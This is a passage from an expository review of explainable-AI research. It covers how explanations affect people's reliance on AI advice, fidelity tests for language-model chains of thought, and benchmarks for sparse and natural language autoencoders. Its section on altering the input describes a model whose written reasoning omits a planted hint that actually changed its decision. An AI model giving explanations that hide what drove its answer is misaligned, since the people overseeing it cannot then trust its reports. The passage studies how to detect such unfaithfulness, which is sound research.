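This makes sense given how the researchers defined "correct." They called the examples incorrect if at least two of the three photographs showed a species other than the one the AI had named. Three matching photographs make the AI's answer look well supported, whether or not it is right, while photographs of three different species make it look doubtful. Matching examples also made non-experts more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, so they increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

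The definition also differs from fidelity. If the model found three different species most similar to the new bird, showing them is an accurate account of the model and a useful warning. The study shows that people respond to whether an explanation agrees with the advice, but it is weaker evidence about whether they benefit from fidelity. Nobody in the study received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether explanations helped the experts.

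Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) included that comparison in *Don't Be Fooled*. They asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style and focused on explanations of correct advice.

| Support | Accuracy with the support | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Gain over the initial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 13.8 points |
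| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 13.7 points |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 11.2 points |

People given correct explanations were significantly more accurate during the task than people given incorrect ones. People given incorrect explanations of good advice were not significantly less accurate than people given the advice alone.

According to the paper's abstract, incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later without the AI, but the evidence for this is weak. In the final test, the difference between the correct-explanation and incorrect-explanation groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Subtracting each group's gain from its final score also shows that the correct-explanation group started almost seven points ahead. Most of its final lead was therefore present at the start, and some of its lead during the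 task may have been too.

Spitzer and colleagues found that trust was slightly higher in the groups given correct explanations (49%) or incorrect ones (47%) than in the group given advice alone (45%). In a related experiment with logic puzzles, Cabitza and Natali (2024) paired accurate advice with misleading explanations and describe an "XAI halo effect" in which the explanations influenced participants. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs would win, and found that participants tended to go with their own intuition.

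### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this research. The figure of 370 given earlier comes from this meta-analysis and counts separate results from 106 experiments, not 370 studies. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks.

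That comparison is demanding. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with help from an AI that is right 85% of the time, the combination counts as a loss, even though her patients are better off than before. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, combinations were most likely to succeed when people alone were better than the AI, or when the task was to create something.

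*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues showing that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit beyond the AI's prediction alone. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which reports an experiment with real datasets. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

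Better decisions do seem possible. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent judgements from people and an AI reliably gives a better result than either alone. Problems arise when people see the AI's output and have to combine it with their own judgement themselves. The paper argues that experiments should give people more opportunity to learn how to do this.

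People may combine their own judgement with an AI's badly because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a loan officer is worried about an applicant's late payments, and the AI also predicts a default. If the AI based its prediction on the same late payments, the prediction is not a second reason to refuse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake mathematically. An ideal user who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the AI or her own unaided judgement. For real users, a more capable AI can make the joint decision less accurate. In principle, a faithful attribution could help by showing the officer that the AI had also relied on the late payments.

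### When explanations helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from explanations on one task and a large benefit on another. The participants were university students, and the researchers chose questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time.

In the task without a benefit, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They were right 25% of the time alone and between 54% and 61% of the time with the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a heatmap, a written explanation from a language model, or the AI's probability for each option. When the AI was wrong, students with probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time and students with written explanations 16.2% of the time. The difference across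 the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but each group had only 20 students.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further.

In the other task, 80 students in four groups answered LSAT questions. "Errors corrected" means the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

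| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Like the users of the discriminating explanation, students given the language model's explanations accepted more correct advice and corrected more errors. They were the only group to score above the AI's 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

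An LSAT answer follows from a short text, so a student can check a written argument for it line by line, which is harder to do for a pattern of shapes. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. Spitzer and colleagues report that Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that explanations reduced overreliance if they made the AI's advice easier to check. But Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. They did not measure whether the explanations described how the AI had reached its answers, and a sound argument can help a student even if it does not describe this.

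For the visual puzzles, the researchers also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if a computer had chosen between each student's answer and the AI's. The computer would have accepted the AI's answer if the AI gave one option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers did this calculation after the experiment, using those students' answers, so a new experiment might show a smaller advantage.

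People can also benefit from information about when an AI fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of cases. In experiments with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, these descriptions could raise joint accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. These two effects correspond to the two rates in the formula. The descriptions don't explain individual predictions, so the usual fidelity scores don't apply to them.

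Examples have helped in some image experiments, including Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet test. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports gains from explanations that match parts of a photograph with parts of similar photographs. Examples are less useful when the right and wrong answers look alike. In the same paper, 21 users who saw nearest neighbours accepted the AI's claim that a California gull was a western gull.

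### Professionals and real decisions

Most of these participants were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a few minutes. Professionals know more about their cases, so they could be better at spotting the AI's errors, but they may also need its help less. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* cites research in which AI predictions did not improve expert radiologists' decisions. The fraud-detection study used to check SimEvals found no significant difference between explanation methods, but it was small.

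Small samples make it especially hard to tell whether an explanation helps people catch errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a loan officer reviews 50 applications, the AI will be wrong on only about ten. With ten cases, an estimate of how often she accepts wrong advice has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from a known 60% to 50%, a bank would need about 190 cases where the AI is wrong. If it compared officers who have explanations with officers who do not, it would need about 390 such cases in each group.

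The bank would also have to know which advice was wrong. It can find out whether approved applicants repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. A test on past loans therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations help officers notice when the AI wrongly recommends a refusal.

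## Do the same proxies work for explanations from language models?

A language model can write its own explanation. Suppose a bank gives a model the file of the applicant who wanted to repay over 48 months, and the model writes, "The applicant wants 48 months, while approved applicants average about 18. Longer loans default more often, so refuse." Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought if the model writes it before its answer, and usually call it a natural language explanation if the model writes it afterwards to justify the answer.

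The scores described so far don't apply directly to a language model's written explanation, because infidelity requires a number for each feature and a deletion test requires a ranking, and the text contains neither. Plausibility is also even less informative than usual, because language models write fluent reasons whether or not those reasons affected the answer.

### Altering the input

One fidelity test adds something to the input that might sway the model:

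1. Ask the model for a decision and its reasoning.
2. Add a hint to the file, such as a note that a senior officer favours approval.
3. Ask again. If the decision changes to approval, check whether the new reasoning mentions the note.

If the model now approves the loan and gives the applicant's steady job as the reason, its explanation has left out something that affected the decision. But the test detects only influences that the researcher thought of adding, and only when they change the decision. Its results also depend on what counts as mentioning the hint, which is why Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left it out of their comparison of fidelity scores in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

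Another score, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to measure how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the written reasoning, then calculates how similar the two sets of values are. A high score means the answer and the reasoning depended on the same words. The reasoning could still be wrong about the effect of those words, for example by claiming that a 48-month term lowered the risk.

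### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

When the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers can interfere with it and see what the model does next. Lanham and colleagues proposed four versions of this test:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after "Approved applicants average about 18" and ask for the decision.
- **Adding a mistake:** change "48 months" to "12 months" and let the model continue from there.
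- **Filler tokens:** replace the reasoning with a row of dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the first part without changing its meaning and let the model write the rest.

Sun and colleagues score each version by how much the probability of the original answer falls:

score = p(original answer with the intact reasoning) − p(original answer with the altered reasoning)

If the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. A higher score is better in the first three versions. With paraphrasing, the score should be close to 0 because the meaning has not changed. The calculation is similar to the one for comprehensiveness, except that the researcher alters the model's own text instead of its input.

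A large fall shows that the model uses what it has written, but the text may still omit the real cause. Suppose the senior officer's note leads the model to write about the applicant's steady job, and the model then follows its own argument. The reasoning could pass all four versions without mentioning the note. A small fall is also ambiguous, because a model may reason exactly as the text describes without needing to write anything down. A row of dots is an unusual input, so the out-of-distribution problem applies here too.

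Tutek and colleagues alter the model instead of the text. They train it to forget the knowledge behind one step, such as the claim that longer loans default more often, and check whether the answer changes. The score can be the share of steps for which forgetting changes the answer. This tests knowledge stored in the model, but only if the text mentions it. The method is also hard to use on arithmetic, because making a model forget a number can disrupt unrelated calculations.

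### Predicting answers to related questions

Researchers can adapt forward simulation to written explanations. A reader who has seen the explanation of the refusal predicts what the model would decide if the same applicant asked for an 18-month loan. The researchers then run the model on that application and compare the two answers. Some readers should make predictions without the explanation, since anyone might guess that a shorter loan is safer.

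An explanation can pass this test by naming something that is only correlated with the real cause. If the model responds to the size of a loan, and loans with long terms are usually large, an explanation that cites the term will lead to correct predictions about most applications. To expose the error, the researcher has to include small loans with long terms or large loans with short ones.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses two automated scores, one of which averages a related check with two others. In the related check, the model writes questions based on its own explanation, and the test is whether the explanation answers them. This measures how informative the explanation is, but not whether the model would behave as it implies. The second check rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and tests whether the model changes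 its prediction. The third removes key words from the input and tests whether the model recognises that the remaining information is insufficient.

The second score uses only rewriting. The model receives the rewritten explanation in a new session, and the original counts as faithful if the model switches to the new answer. A model that always followed the explanation it was given would pass every time, even when its original explanation was false.

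### Training a model towards one fidelity score

If these scores all measure fidelity, training a model to improve one of them should improve the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with a framework called FaithMATE, which is also described in a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought, and the researchers scored them with one fidelity test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on all six tests (the four text alterations, CC-SHAP and the forgetting test). They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic.

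Training a model to improve one of the four alteration scores also improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons (67%), compared with about half expected by chance. But training a model to react to added mistakes made its paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because a model scores well on paraphrasing by ignoring changes to its text, while it scores well on the other three by responding to them.

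The table shows the results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on OpenBookQA.

| Trained towards | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
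| Early answering and filler tokens, merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Training towards filler tokens raised the early-answering score more than training towards early answering did. The last row is for a model that combines the changes from two separate training runs. Merging them tripled the early-answering score but moved the paraphrasing score further from 0. The merged model may depend more on its written text, including the wording.

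Sun and colleagues conclude that the forgetting test is the more reliable training target. Training towards it improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), while training towards one of the four alterations improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 (83%). These rates are almost the same, and the first excludes five comparisons from one training run. Their conclusion is better supported by the size of the gains, which varied more when training towards the alterations. On LogiQA, training towards filler tokens produced 79% of the gain in the forgetting score that came from training towards the forgetting test itself, but training towards early answering produced only 23%.

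Most of the gains were small, averaging 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training. One example shows a possible reason for the gains. When asked for a good way to improve health, a model chose a spa trip but wrote that the main benefit was often beauty treatment or stress relief, which might not improve general health. After training, it chose the same answer and cited the fact it had been given, that rest is good for health. Sun and colleagues found that gains shared by several of the alteration scores came mainly from this kind of agreement between reasoning and answer. But a text can agree with an answer without describing how the model reached it, and they do not claim to have shown that any of the scores is valid.

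### Choosing explanations for a model to read

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations with higher fidelity scores are more useful to a language model. In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new question, and adding an explanation to each example can make the model more accurate. The researchers tested four models on six tasks, with six examples per prompt. The explanations came from the tested model, from another model or, for two tasks, from people.

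The researchers chose the models' own explanations with the highest or lowest fidelity scores. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with choosing explanations at random. The last column is the average of the study's results for the five tasks other than maths.

| Explanations chosen | All six tasks | Maths | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest combined score | +1.0 | +7.3 | −0.3 |
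| Highest rewriting score | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| Lowest combined score | −3.5 | −4.8 | −3.2 |
| Lowest rewriting score | −4.1 | −38.3 | +2.8 |

Over all six tasks, explanations with high scores appear slightly helpful and those with low scores harmful. But outside maths, the explanations with the lowest rewriting scores helped more than those with the highest. The 7.3-point gain in maths came from one model that improved by 35 points, while the other three changed little or did worse.

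The combined score and the rewriting score gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations, partly because of how Dhaini and colleagues set the thresholds. They labelled only the top quarter of explanations faithful on the combined score, but did not fix the share labelled faithful on the rewriting score. If that share had been three-quarters, the two scores would have disagreed about at least half of the explanations even if they had ranked them all identically.

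Explanations could be useful without describing the tested model. On a test of recognising sarcasm, the four models averaged 59% with examples alone, 56% with their own explanations and 81% with explanations by o3-mini, which was not one of the tested models. Even the models' own explanations were poorly suited to a fidelity score, because they justified answers the models had not given. The examples were questions a model had got wrong, and it wrote its explanations after being told the right answer.

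### Scores for internal features

Researchers also try to explain what the numbers inside a language model represent. These are a type of concept-based explanation, a category that accounted for 31% of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, compared with 18% for feature attribution and heatmaps.

While processing text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these patterns features too, but they are internal to the model rather than parts of the input. Researchers hope each internal feature represents one concept, such as legal language.

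Developers mostly judge sparse autoencoders by two proxies. Sparsity is how few internal features are active at once. Reconstruction is how closely their sum matches the original activation, often expressed as

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that a dictionary of unlimited size could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one internal feature at a time, and still reveal nothing about the model. A constant explanation can likewise get a perfect max-sensitivity score without revealing anything about the model.

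Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench, a set of eight measures, to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. Some measures test whether one internal feature can detect a concept. Others test whether researchers can use internal features to make a specific change, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs at the same sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. For most designs, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but made concepts harder to separate.

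Some of the measures used to reach these conclusions are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, audited five of the eight measures and a newer version of one of them. Two of the original measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, switch off the internal features linked to a concept and check what simple classifiers can still detect. When they switched off 500 features, both scores fell as an autoencoder's training went on, as if training made it worse. On artificial data with known answers, Spurious Correlation Removal also ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones.

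Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these measures, so the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared. Its lead in detecting concepts is more credible because Chanin found that scores of this kind tracked the known answers reasonably well. But when Chanin compared four similar versions of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

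In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%.

They also ran a test on real language models that resembles Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation of image networks. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest. Scores hardly changed:

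| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making specific changes | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These autoencoders still learned something, because the trained parts could compensate for the random ones. In one version, training could also turn each internal feature up to about 37 degrees away from its random starting direction. Even so, a developer could not use such scores to show that an autoencoder had found the concepts the model uses. The features an autoencoder finds are also unstable. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

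### Text descriptions of internal features

A language model writes the automatic labels in the table. It reads passages that activate an internal feature, writes a label such as "legal terms", and uses the label to predict which other passages will activate the feature. This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant. A label can score well even if it names something that is only correlated with the real trigger. For example, if the feature responds to formal writing and most of the formal passages in the test are contracts, "legal terms" will score well.

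Natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method from Anthropic, use text instead of a dictionary to represent a model's activations. One copy of the model describes an activation in a few short pieces of text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this score does not measure whether the description is true. The first copy might write "the applicant seems dishonest" for every long loan. The second copy could learn that this phrase stands for a long term and rebuild the activation accurately from a false sentence. To keep the descriptions readable, Anthropic's researchers start the training with ordinary summaries and penalise departures from that style,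 but this does not make the descriptions accurate.

A more independent check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one case, the description indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted both descriptions into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal link between an internal state and the output, but argue that this doesn't settle whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else.

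### Explanations for checking facts

People may use written explanations differently from heatmaps, because they can compare a written argument with its sources. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another study in Sun's thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

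Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the AI was. One group also saw the AI's explanation of its uncertainty, based on the passages that most affected its certainty. Another group saw an explanation of the verdict.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
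| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation, but reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the explanations did not help them tell the two apart.

People who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, but they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations may have saved time without causing more mistakes, at least when the evidence was one click away. If people had needed to search for it, they might have relied on the explanations and not checked at all. Written explanations did improve decisions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, but the students had to pick the right answer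 themselves and could not postpone the decision pending further research.

Warren and colleagues did not measure the fidelity of the explanations, and they edited some of them slightly for consistency. Their results therefore show how people respond to written explanations, but not whether more faithful ones would have helped.

### Finding mistakes in written reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. GPT-5 answered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the researchers kept 27 that it had answered correctly in every format. They inserted one mistake into some of the solutions. Fifty participants then looked for mistakes, rated how easy the reasoning was to understand and chose the format they preferred overall.

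| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Mistakes located | Ease of understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
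| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

A false alarm is a report of a mistake in a correct solution. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating mistakes. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match how well a format helps them check the reasoning.

The percentages make the evidence for that mismatch look stronger than it is. Only two more people preferred the plan (13) than plain reasoning (11). When looking for mistakes, each person judged only one solution in each format, and only some of those solutions were correct. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates would fit 2 errors in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. The gap in locating mistakes, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to attribute to chance. But participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have found a mistake by comparing solutions,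 which a user with a single answer could not do.

Ratings were a better guide than preferences in this study. People rated plain reasoning the easiest to understand, and it also had the best results on both measures of checking. The other formats did not follow this pattern. People located 90.5% of the mistakes in the series of smaller problems, although they rated it the second hardest to understand.
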